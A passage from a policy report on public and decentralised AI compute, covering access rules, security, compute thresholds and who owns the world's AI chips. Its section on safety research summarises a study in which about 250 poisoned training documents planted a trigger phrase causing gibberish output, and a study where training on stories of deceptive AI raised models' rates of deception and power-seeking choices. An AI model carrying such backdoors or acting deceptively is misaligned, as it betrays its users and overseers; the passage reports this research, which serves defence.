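| Limits on use | Approved project only; nothing unlawful or for financial gain | Approved project only; no "illegal or immoral purposes" | No military use of results | Approved project only; ethics follow the member institution's policies |
| Checks on people | The lead researcher vets the team | Due diligence assessment; login through an approved institution | The lead researcher needs a contract with an eligible organisation | The lead researcher certifies that users belong to a member and live in the US |
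| Export rules | Users must obey export law | Users must obey UK and US export law | – | No remote access from restricted countries |
| Security incidents | Users must "immediately report" any suspected breach | Users must report a compromised system | – | – |
| Power to stop work | Suspend or end access | Halt programs, suspend access, close accounts | – | Suspend or end access without notice |

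EuroHPC had the clearest restriction on use, a promise to "not use the project results for military purposes". This restriction may not last, because the Council removed EuroHPC's civilian focus in January 2026. A EuroHPC JU guide to the AI factories lists three general commitments for users: crediting the machine, helping to publicise the results and submitting a report.

In Britain, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires researchers who work with material that could radicalise people to get written permission from a research ethics committee. It has no similar requirement for a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Export law covers part of that gap by restricting the transfer of some sensitive technology abroad, but a researcher can build a dangerous model without exporting anything.

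The Isambard-AI terms also forbid commercial use, although the government awards time on the machine to start-ups. Those companies presumably have separate agreements, which may set different conditions.

Empire AI leaves ethics to its members. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research, so a project that trains a model on public text may never come before one.

In its 2023 final report, the American task force that designed NAIRR proposed an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people to evaluate how award-holders used the resource and help write criteria for judging proposals. It also proposed that every user complete training each year. The board would have focused on privacy, civil rights and bias, though its remit also included "AI risks and blind spots". NSF's 2025 description of the operations centre's duties included an elected user forum and security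 requirements but no ethics board. NSF kept the option of forming its own advisory board.

India's eligibility rules cover the applicant's standing but not what a project might do. The committee that reviews large requests could consider misuse, but IndiaAI approves smaller requests automatically.

On Akash, no central body reviews what a job is for. Each provider decides which jobs to bid for, and a company that runs a website for customers can set its own terms. A customer turned away by one provider can try another. Screening is still possible on a pooled network if someone controls the software. AI Horde's developers, for example, added an automatic filter against sexual images of children.

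It is hard to know how often programmes use these powers. NAIRR and EuroHPC publish lists of approved projects but no lists of refusals with reasons, and there is no well-known case of a public programme refusing or stopping an AI project because it was dangerous. OpenMined complained that NAIRR had rejected some early proposals "without clear recourse", but did not mention safety grounds. Programmes could publish the number of projects they refuse or stop for safety reasons without naming the applicants.

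### Protecting machines, data and models

Shared academic computers are difficult to secure because thousands of people at different organisations log in to them. In May 2020, attackers used stolen login details to enter supercomputers across Europe, and apparently mined cryptocurrency on some of them. One target was ARCHER in Edinburgh, which its operators took offline for more than a week. Similar attackers today could use the GPUs for AI or copy models that other people have trained.

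Operators now put much of their effort into controlling who uses their systems. ACCESS users must accept the rules again every 12 months and may not share accounts, and lead researchers must remove people who leave a project. Bristol gives each person a separate identity for each project and can require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. UKRI requires the projects it funds to obey national security law and a vetting scheme for some foreign researchers, and it won't support new collaborations with Russia. The criteria for choosing who hosts a EuroHPC machine include the security of the building and its computer systems, according to EUR-Lex.

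The incident-reporting duties cover stolen accounts and compromised computers. They do not require researchers to tell ACCESS or Bristol if they discover that a new model has a dangerous skill. An operator that knew early could restrict access to the model's files while specialists assessed the risk.

Protection for sensitive data varies. The National Research Platform's *Acceptable Use Policy* warns that the service isn't secure enough for health records or other legally protected data. Empire AI accepts only non-confidential data, although in 2025 it was planning to support health records. The US task force wanted NAIRR to have a separate secure zone for sensitive data, and NSF has since funded demonstration projects that include secure environments.

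Isambard-AI accepts sensitive data. Prima Mente uses the machine to study Alzheimer's disease with data from National Health Service (NHS) patients. Emma Hindley, the official responsible for public compute, told the University of Bristol that patients wouldn't want that data handled anywhere less safe. The university calls the machine "NHS-secure" in *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

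Under the facility's general terms, users may process information up to the government's "official sensitive" level, but must apply the extra controls themselves because the facility "will not apply them automatically". They are also responsible for securing their own models. The university doesn't back up users' data, and it limits most of its liability to £1,000. A health project may have a stricter agreement, but a small team relying on the general terms would need considerable security expertise of its own.

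India depends on the security of each private cloud company that supplies GPUs. Its plan for a government-controlled cluster suggests that the ministry doesn't consider their security enough for the most sensitive work. Trusting the supplier is harder on Akash, where a customer may know little about the machine's owner.

### Safety research on public machines

The best-known safety study to use Isambard-AI tested how easily an attacker could corrupt a language model through its training data. Alex Souly of the UK AI Security Institute worked on it with researchers from Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to corrupt.

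The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents to the training text that taught each model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up only about 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated attack. But the finding gives developers good reason to count suspicious documents instead of relying on a large dataset to dilute them.

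Research like this needs more compute than most academics have. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest model once takes:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion = 2 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 14,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% of peak speed, or five months on the four GPUs available to a typical academic. The study also needed dozens of other training runs. Anthropic could have paid for all of this, so public compute may not have been essential. But public machines let a government institute take part in such work without relying on a company's hardware.

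Isambard-AI probably made more difference to a study by Geodesic Research, a small research group that worked with the AI Security Institute. The group asked whether stories about deceptive AI make a model more likely to behave deceptively once it learns that it is an AI. Puria Radmard and colleagues controlled everything the models read:

1. They wrote artificial news, research articles and fiction that showed AI behaving well or badly.
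2. They trained otherwise similar models from scratch with different amounts of this material.
3. They compared how often the models chose harmful actions, such as deception or seeking power.

Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions more often, and text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. The University of Bristol says the positive material had a strong effect even when it made up only 0.1% of the data. In the team's paper, which tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, extra positive examples cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Further training to turn the models into assistants weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

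The models chose between actions in written scenarios, and their choices may not predict how a more capable system would act with real tools. Still, only a team that can train several models from scratch can run this experiment, because a finished model's training data already includes many stories about AI. The university reports that OpenAI has since used Geodesic's data in its own experiments, which is better evidence of value than the number of GPU-hours used.

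In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers a way to study models that are too large for their own computers. Northeastern University leads it with a grant from NSF, and it uses NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a GPU cluster in Illinois. An experiment works roughly like this:

1. The service loads an open-weight model on its own GPUs.
2. A researcher writes a program that specifies which of the model's internal calculations to record or change, and sends it over the internet.
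3. The service runs the model, applies the changes and returns the results.
4. Other researchers use the same loaded copy for their own experiments.

The fabric has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Four H100 GPUs have only 320 gigabytes of memory in total, so sharing one copy is far cheaper than giving each laboratory enough GPUs to load its own. Commercial services usually return only the model's finished text, which is of little use to researchers trying to trace how the model produced it. The fabric is a research tool, so its contribution to safety depends on what its users discover.

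India spends little on safety work compared with compute. The cabinet set aside about Rs 0.2 billion for "Safe and Trusted AI", or 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. This money has paid for university projects on subjects such as bias and making models forget particular data.

### What became of NAIRR's safety priority

NAIRR began with a much stronger commitment to safety. President Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot. The first call put that theme ahead of all others and listed five kinds of work:

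- testing and evaluating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- defending models against attacks
- ensuring that models reflect society's values and obey safety guarantees.

The theme was broad, and the first round covered crop pests, medical images and the safety of language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects*.

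Safety lost its special status within months. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as one of 13 focus areas in the call that opened in May 2024. Biden was still president, so the change of government can't explain this first step. NSF probably wanted the resource to support more fields of science once it had met the order's deadline.

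President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). By that September, "interpretability, security, and trust" was the last of NAIRR's four overall goals. NSF's suggested measures of success included patents, start-ups, jobs and conference papers, but nothing specific to safety. When NSF announced the new operations centre a year later, it didn't mention AI safety.

Safety research has continued, for example in the Louisiana team's study of hidden malicious code. The wording of calls and announcements is also a poor measure of how researchers use their computing time. NSF could measure the share used for safety properly by classifying the projects on its public list and publishing the GPU-hours used for safety work each year.

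### Large sites and compute thresholds

A large facility has one operator, who knows the customers, records how many chips each job uses and can switch a job off. Its electricity and cooling needs also make it hard to hide. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half, so its operator would almost certainly notice. If the same work were spread over 1,000 owners with eight H100s each, each owner would see about 70,000 GPU-hours, less than half of a British Innovator award. A regulator would have to combine information from all of them to see the whole run.

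Several laws use training compute to identify the models that need most attention. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Those duties ended with the order. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's Senate Bill 53, which created the CalCompute consortium, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP.

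Apertus reached about 63% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Covenant-72B, the largest model trained over the internet, reached about 5%. General compute thresholds have therefore had little effect on public and decentralised training so far. That could change soon, since Sarvam's award in India was large enough for a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Biology is a more immediate concern. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a fairly small model of this kind might help someone create a dangerous organism. An Innovator award on Isambard-AI could supply twice that amount, and a full Sovereign AI award could supply 14 times the threshold. Most biological projects have medical aims and pose little danger, but AIRR offers enough compute for the few that might be dangerous. Its Gateway criteria therefore set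 a poor precedent for the larger routes, because they include no question about misuse.

Operators' records are particularly useful because public descriptions of a training run can be misleading. The University of Bristol describes one of Prima Mente's models as having 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × 100 billion × 80 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

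That is almost five times the EU threshold. However, the company's award of one million GPU-hours could supply only about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3% of the higher figure. The model may use only some of its parameters for each token, or the team may not have trained on all of the data. An inspector could determine how much compute was used from Isambard-AI's usage logs.

Decentralised training doesn't change how much compute counts towards a legal threshold, so a developer who passes the threshold still has the same duties. It mainly makes the law harder to enforce. No single cloud company sees the full run, the machines may be in several countries, and a rule about clusters in one building doesn't apply. If a network had no central organisation, it would also be unclear who the developer was.

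Regulators haven't yet faced that last problem. A company has had a central role in every main internet training run, so they would know whom to contact. These runs are also far smaller than frontier runs, which leaves time to write rules that count compute across all sites and make whoever organises or releases a model responsible for it. Those rules would also suit large companies that train one model in several data centres.

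Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, since DeepSeek-V3 used less of it than Apertus but was more capable. Testing what finished models can do would catch some cases that compute thresholds miss, wherever the developer trained them.

### The safety benefits of openness

Supporters of public and decentralised compute can reply that tight central control has its own risks. If only a few companies can train and examine large models, outsiders have to trust what those companies choose to publish. Researchers with their own compute can check claims and study problems that a company would rather ignore. Geodesic's experiments and the Deep Inference Fabric support this argument, since both depend on access to a model's training or internal calculations. Apertus does too, because outsiders can examine how its developers assembled the training data.

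Openness does much less to prevent deliberate misuse. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses, but its developers have no practical way to monitor how everyone uses the model. Similarly, Akash's public ledger records leases and payments, but not whether a customer trained something dangerous.

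Outside scrutiny can also be useful without every result being published immediately. In its first call, NAIRR specified that "all project results must be open and publishable", and directed teams with commercial secrets to discuss them with the computing centre. The call included no similar provision for hazardous findings. A team that found a serious flaw in a widely used coding assistant might need to warn the manufacturer and wait for a fix before publishing, as is common in computer security. Programmes could allow such delays and have an independent reviewer check that researchers don't use them to hide ordinary results.

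## Do these models reduce the concentration of AI compute?

Public, cooperative and decentralised compute has given thousands of people machine time, but it has barely changed who owns the world's AI chips. The main machines and networks covered so far add up to about 0.5% of the world total. Five American companies own 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Who owns the world's AI compute

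Google owns the most AI compute, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these come from its own TPU chips. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71% of the total. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, and their share has fallen.

That leaves about 24% for everyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, used about 3% of the total at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI owned most of what it used, and the cloud company CoreWeave probably owned more than SpaceXAI did. All other cloud companies, businesses, governments and laboratories therefore share at most 18%.

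Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* and its ownership data rest on three steps:

1. Researchers estimate how many chips each designer has sold, using company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage.
2. They convert the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds in an 8-bit number format.
3. They divide the chips between owners, using companies' disclosures and reports of large purchases.

The results are uncertain. For most individual chips, the top of the estimate's 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. The data cover only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips, and don't subtract retired ones. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's and doesn't track which country chips are in, so those in an American company's data centre in Asia count as American.

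China's share is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is just over 5% of the world's chips, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, while the Chinese government's figure for the same date is equivalent to about 1.6 million. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled Nvidia chips and smaller Chinese brands, which may explain part of the gap. The two figures also measure speed differently. By either figure, China has far less AI compute than the United States.

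Estimates of the world's AI compute differ mainly because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 17.1 million. Its growth rate and its figure for Nvidia's share match Epoch AI's, so this is probably an earlier version of the same data rather than an independent check. Stanford HAI also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country, but a small server room counts as much as a giant AI site in that total.

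All these totals are out of date. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the 20 million would be roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

### How public and shared machines compare

Meta's Prometheus data centre was the largest in the world in May 2026, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The table compares it with the main public and shared holdings.

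| Holding | H100-equivalents | Share of Prometheus | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 3.2% | Chip count |
| GPUs bought by South Korea in 2025 | 13,000–32,500 | 1.7–4.3% | Chip count; the range runs from all H100s to all B200s |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,800 | 1.4% | Chip count |
| IndiaAI GPUs in use, early 2026 | 7,400 | 1.0% | Assumes the average chip matches an H100 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,400 | 0.7% | Chip count |
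| Four decentralised networks | 1,700 | 0.2% | Chips that customers' spending would rent |
| NAIRR's five university centres, US | 1,600 | 0.2% | Chip count, with an A100 as a third of an H100 |
| Empire AI, New York | 900 | 0.1% | Peak speed |
| Snellius, Netherlands | 440 | 0.06% | Chip count, with an A100 as a third of an H100 |

The public and shared holdings total 65,000–85,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of Prometheus and 0.4–0.5% of the 16 million running worldwide. OpenAI alone used 1.7 million at the end of 2025, more than 20 times as many.

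The table omits EuroHPC's other machines, Britain's Zenith and the US Department of Energy's supercomputers. The largest of these, El Capitan, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100 by Epoch AI's conversion, but it is used mainly for nuclear weapons research. Even if a full count were five times the table's total, it would still be under 3% of the world's compute.

Without the machines and networks in the table, the five American companies' share would be about 71.4% instead of 71%. To bring it back to its early 2024 level of 63%, others would have needed another 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or more than 100 machines the size of JUPITER. At Epoch AI's figure of $25,000 per H100, the chips alone would have cost over $60 billion.

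### Whether the public share has grown

The public share of AI compute has fallen even as governments have built more. Private clusters held 40% of AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Total computing power grew by a factor of 1.8 a year in public clusters and 2.7 in private ones, so public compute shrank by a third each year relative to private compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds a similar gap between the leading systems in each sector, which grew by a factor of 1.9 a year for public machines and 2.7 for private ones.

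The fall in the public sector's share is more reliable than the percentages themselves. The true share is probably much lower than 20%, and was probably below 60% in 2019 too, because the estimates come from a list of known clusters, and governments usually announce their supercomputers while companies can keep theirs secret. A 20% share of the compute running at the end of 2025 would be 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or more than 130 supercomputers the size of JUPITER.

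Spending shows a similar imbalance, although these figures cover all of AI, not just compute. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

Governments are now announcing projects faster. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists more government-backed AI infrastructure projects for the first quarter of 2026 than for all of 2024. But these are announcements, and companies will own many of the projects.

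Europe's gigafactories are the most ambitious test. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each, with every chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would add 1.75 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, it will reach about 200 million H100-equivalents by then, and the gigafactories would hold under 1% of it. Even if the stock only doubled from its late 2026 level, they would hold under 2%. Public authorities would control only the machine time they bought.

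### Who supplies the chips

Public programmes have done little to reduce dependence on a few suppliers. Nvidia designed the chips that provide just over 60% of the world's AI compute, but at least 86% of the public and shared compute in the table. Google and Amazon can design chips for their own data centres, whereas a university usually has to buy what is on sale.

Some public buyers choose suppliers other than Nvidia. The US Department of Energy bought AMD chips for El Capitan and the earlier Frontier. Adding El Capitan to the table would reduce Nvidia's share to between 51% and 59%. Finland's LUMI and Cambridge's Zenith also use AMD chips, as will France's Alice Recoque. India's approved suppliers offer chips from Intel and AMD as well as Nvidia.

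But switching to another chip designer rarely changes the manufacturer, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including AMD's. Stanford HAI describes the global supply chain as dependent on this one company in Taiwan, though TSMC's American expansion began operating in 2025.

China has moved furthest from Nvidia. In 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's exports after the United States tightened export controls. Chinese subsidies for domestic chips may have helped, but the lack of Nvidia chips probably had a larger effect, given the timing.

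How much public money goes to Nvidia is harder to estimate, because many contracts combine the chips with servers, networks and buildings. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the Nvidia chips in the table would cost $1.4–1.9 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold almost $20 billion of H100s and similar chips in the third quarter of 2024 alone. Public compute is therefore a tiny part of Nvidia's business.

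Sovereign AI projects are much more important to the company. They made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, by a broad definition that covers any investment a non-US government supports or helps arrange. Most of the compute seems to belong to companies rather than states.

### Who decides what the chips do

The companies that own most compute don't decide how all of it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's central estimates. That is 38% of the compute that was running, compared with the 71% that the five largest owners held. The estimate for each developer has a wide margin of error, and Google DeepMind's ranges from 1 million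 to 2.5 million.

Developers who rent compute control their own experiments but still depend on its owner. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google and SpaceX, which develop competing models. A national programme could offer an alternative, but none in the table has enough chips for a company of Anthropic's size.

Public programmes have had a clearer effect on small decisions, such as which experiments to run. A researcher with a 10,000-hour award can choose an experiment that no company would pay for. NAIRR and AIRR together have supported well over 1,000 projects. Officials and funders usually make the larger decisions about eligibility, priorities and which machines to buy. NAIRR's elected user board will only advise, but SURF's members own their cooperative.

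Control therefore passes mainly from companies to ministries, funding agencies and university managers. This conclusion is based on the programmes' rules, since nobody has measured users' actual influence.

This transfer matters more to some researchers than the public share of compute suggests. An academic with no cloud budget may have only one programme as a realistic source of large-scale compute. If that programme rejects the project or changes its priorities, the academic can't take the work elsewhere. Several independent programmes, or one programme with several access routes, would reduce that risk even if total compute stayed the same.

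### When states hold the compute

In China, by contrast, state-controlled telecoms companies and local government platforms have just over half of the market, according to Guo's figures. If that share applies to the country's 2.6 million H100-equivalents, they hold about 1.4 million, at least 16 times the total in the table. Most of this isn't public compute, though.

A state-linked company can also own compute that an American company uses. Epoch AI projected that the first part of Stargate UAE would reach about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, ten times the size of JUPITER, with G42 as the owner and OpenAI as the user. This would slightly reduce the share of AI compute that the five largest American companies own, but do little for researchers in the Emirates.

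Yew and colleagues borrow a distinction from political theory between "Westphalian" sovereignty, which means keeping outside powers from controlling a country's institutions, and "domestic" sovereignty, which concerns how authority works within the country. A national data centre may protect a government from foreign companies without giving its citizens any more influence. Yew and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that governments can use digital sovereignty to "disguise ambitions to intensify control".

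Governments have powers that companies lack, including policing and censorship, so concentrating compute in government hands carries different risks. A democratic government must also answer to courts, legislators and voters in ways that a cloud company mostly doesn't. These checks work only if people can see how the government uses its compute. Publishing which requests for compute it grants and refuses would therefore help limit state power.

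### The argument that public compute strengthens dominant companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the think tank Common Wealth argue that public compute can strengthen the companies it is meant to offer an alternative to. Davies and Vipra, writing for the institute, don't oppose public compute but warn that governments need to combine it with other measures to shape the market. Their argument depends on several claims, and the evidence for each is different.

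| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies can supply AI hardware | Nvidia designed the chips behind over 60% of the world's compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading chip | Well supported, though the shares are estimates |
| Asking specifically for AI hardware weakens a government's bargaining position | Interviewees told Davies and Vipra that it leaves fewer possible suppliers | Plausible, but rests on interviews rather than prices |
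| Public spending makes the suppliers richer | Most machines in the table use Nvidia chips | True, but the sums are small beside Nvidia's sales |
| Users become dependent on the supplier's software | Nvidia's GPUs require its CUDA software | The requirement is clear; the effect of public programmes is inferred |
| Companies gain influence over the programmes | Donors sit on the committee that matches NAIRR projects with machines | Their role is documented; its effect on decisions is inferred |

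The claim about spending is the least convincing at the current scale. GPUs were scarce in 2026, so Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to other buyers. A public purchase in a shortage may even reduce concentration of ownership slightly, because it takes chips that a large cloud company might have bought. The worry is more serious for sovereign AI projects, which account for a much larger share of Nvidia's sales. It would also be more serious if demand from companies fell and governments kept buying.

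The claim about software is stronger because it doesn't depend on the amount spent. Researchers who learn on Nvidia chips write code for them, and their students and future employers then have a reason to buy Nvidia chips too. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an AI investment firm, finds that Nvidia accounts for about 91% of AI chip mentions in open research papers. Much of this dominance would exist without public programmes, but a programme that offers only Nvidia chips does nothing to reduce it.

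Davies and Vipra also see a tension between creating a national champion and encouraging a wider range of uses. A government that wants a national champion has reason to give a few companies a lot of compute and buy the fastest hardware available. One that wants a wider range of uses might buy cheaper, more varied machines and spend more on training and support. Most of the users they heard about needed only small clusters. India's subsidy was closer to the aim of creating a national champion, since most of it went to model developers.

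If "sovereign AI" only means having a data centre inside the country, a government can buy one from Nvidia and a foreign cloud company and still depend on both. Yew and colleagues cite research that calls this "sovereignty-as-a-service".

### What the critics may overlook

Supporters can fairly argue that independent research can become much stronger while ownership of compute hardly changes, because small amounts can be enough to check the claims of powerful companies. Isambard-AI could supply the compute for the largest training run in the AI Security Institute's study of corrupted data in under three hours. Even with all its other runs, the study used little compute compared with what a leading AI company has.

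A university with access to a public supercomputer can train its own model and study it closely, but it still can't inspect a model that a company keeps private. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 came without their training code. Public compute also hasn't restored universities as major developers. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models, and universities on their own produced one.

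Governments can also influence the market as buyers, and the US Department of Energy has the best record of doing so. In 2017 it awarded six companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia, $258 million to develop technology for its future supercomputers. Its two fastest machines, which it bought later, use AMD chips. The funding and purchases probably helped AMD become a credible alternative to Nvidia, although AMD also invested heavily itself and now sells to large companies such as Microsoft and Meta.

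Smaller buyers have less influence. South Korea's requirement for Korean chips may have helped cause its first tenders to fail, though the tenders had other unpopular terms. A group of countries that promised to buy from a new supplier for several years would have more influence, and EuroHPC already has the legal structure to make joint purchases.

Open-weight models can spread the benefits of compute beyond its owner, because small laboratories and companies can build on them without repeating the original training. Anyone can download Apertus, for example, and adapt it on a far smaller machine than the one used to train it. OLMo 3.1 Think, built by the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieves results similar to Grok 4's on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, according to Stanford HAI.

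But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have all trained influential open models on private machines. Running a model for millions of people also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and running its products. An open model gives a business a choice of suppliers, but a business with many customers will probably still have to rent from one of the large clouds.

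### Remedies that don't require public ownership

Davies and Vipra recommend protecting public compute strategies from industry lobbying, attaching conditions to access, and using other policies against market concentration. Most of these could work alongside public ownership. There is little evidence on which would achieve more for the same money.

Purchasing conditions have the clearest record, though the results are mixed. India's fixed rates made H100 time cheaper for approved users, but many GPUs stood idle and the chips still belong to the cloud companies. The EU's conditions for bidders are untested because no gigafactory exists yet.

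Regulators could use competition law to act directly on the companies that own 71% of the compute. They could block mergers, stop a chip company from favouring certain customers, or make it easier to move between clouds. This might lower prices for far more users than a national supercomputer can serve, but it wouldn't provide free machine time for academics with no cloud budget. Regulators could measure the effect by comparing prices and how often customers switch supplier before and after a decision.

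Governments could also require large cloud companies to reserve some capacity for researchers. 1% of the compute that the five largest owners were running at the end of 2025 would be about 114,000 H100-equivalents, more than everything in the table combined. The reserve would grow as the companies did, whereas a government has to keep buying new machines. But the companies would still own the chips and might offer their oldest ones, and someone would have to pay for the electricity and support. Researchers studying those companies would also need a way to keep their work private from them.
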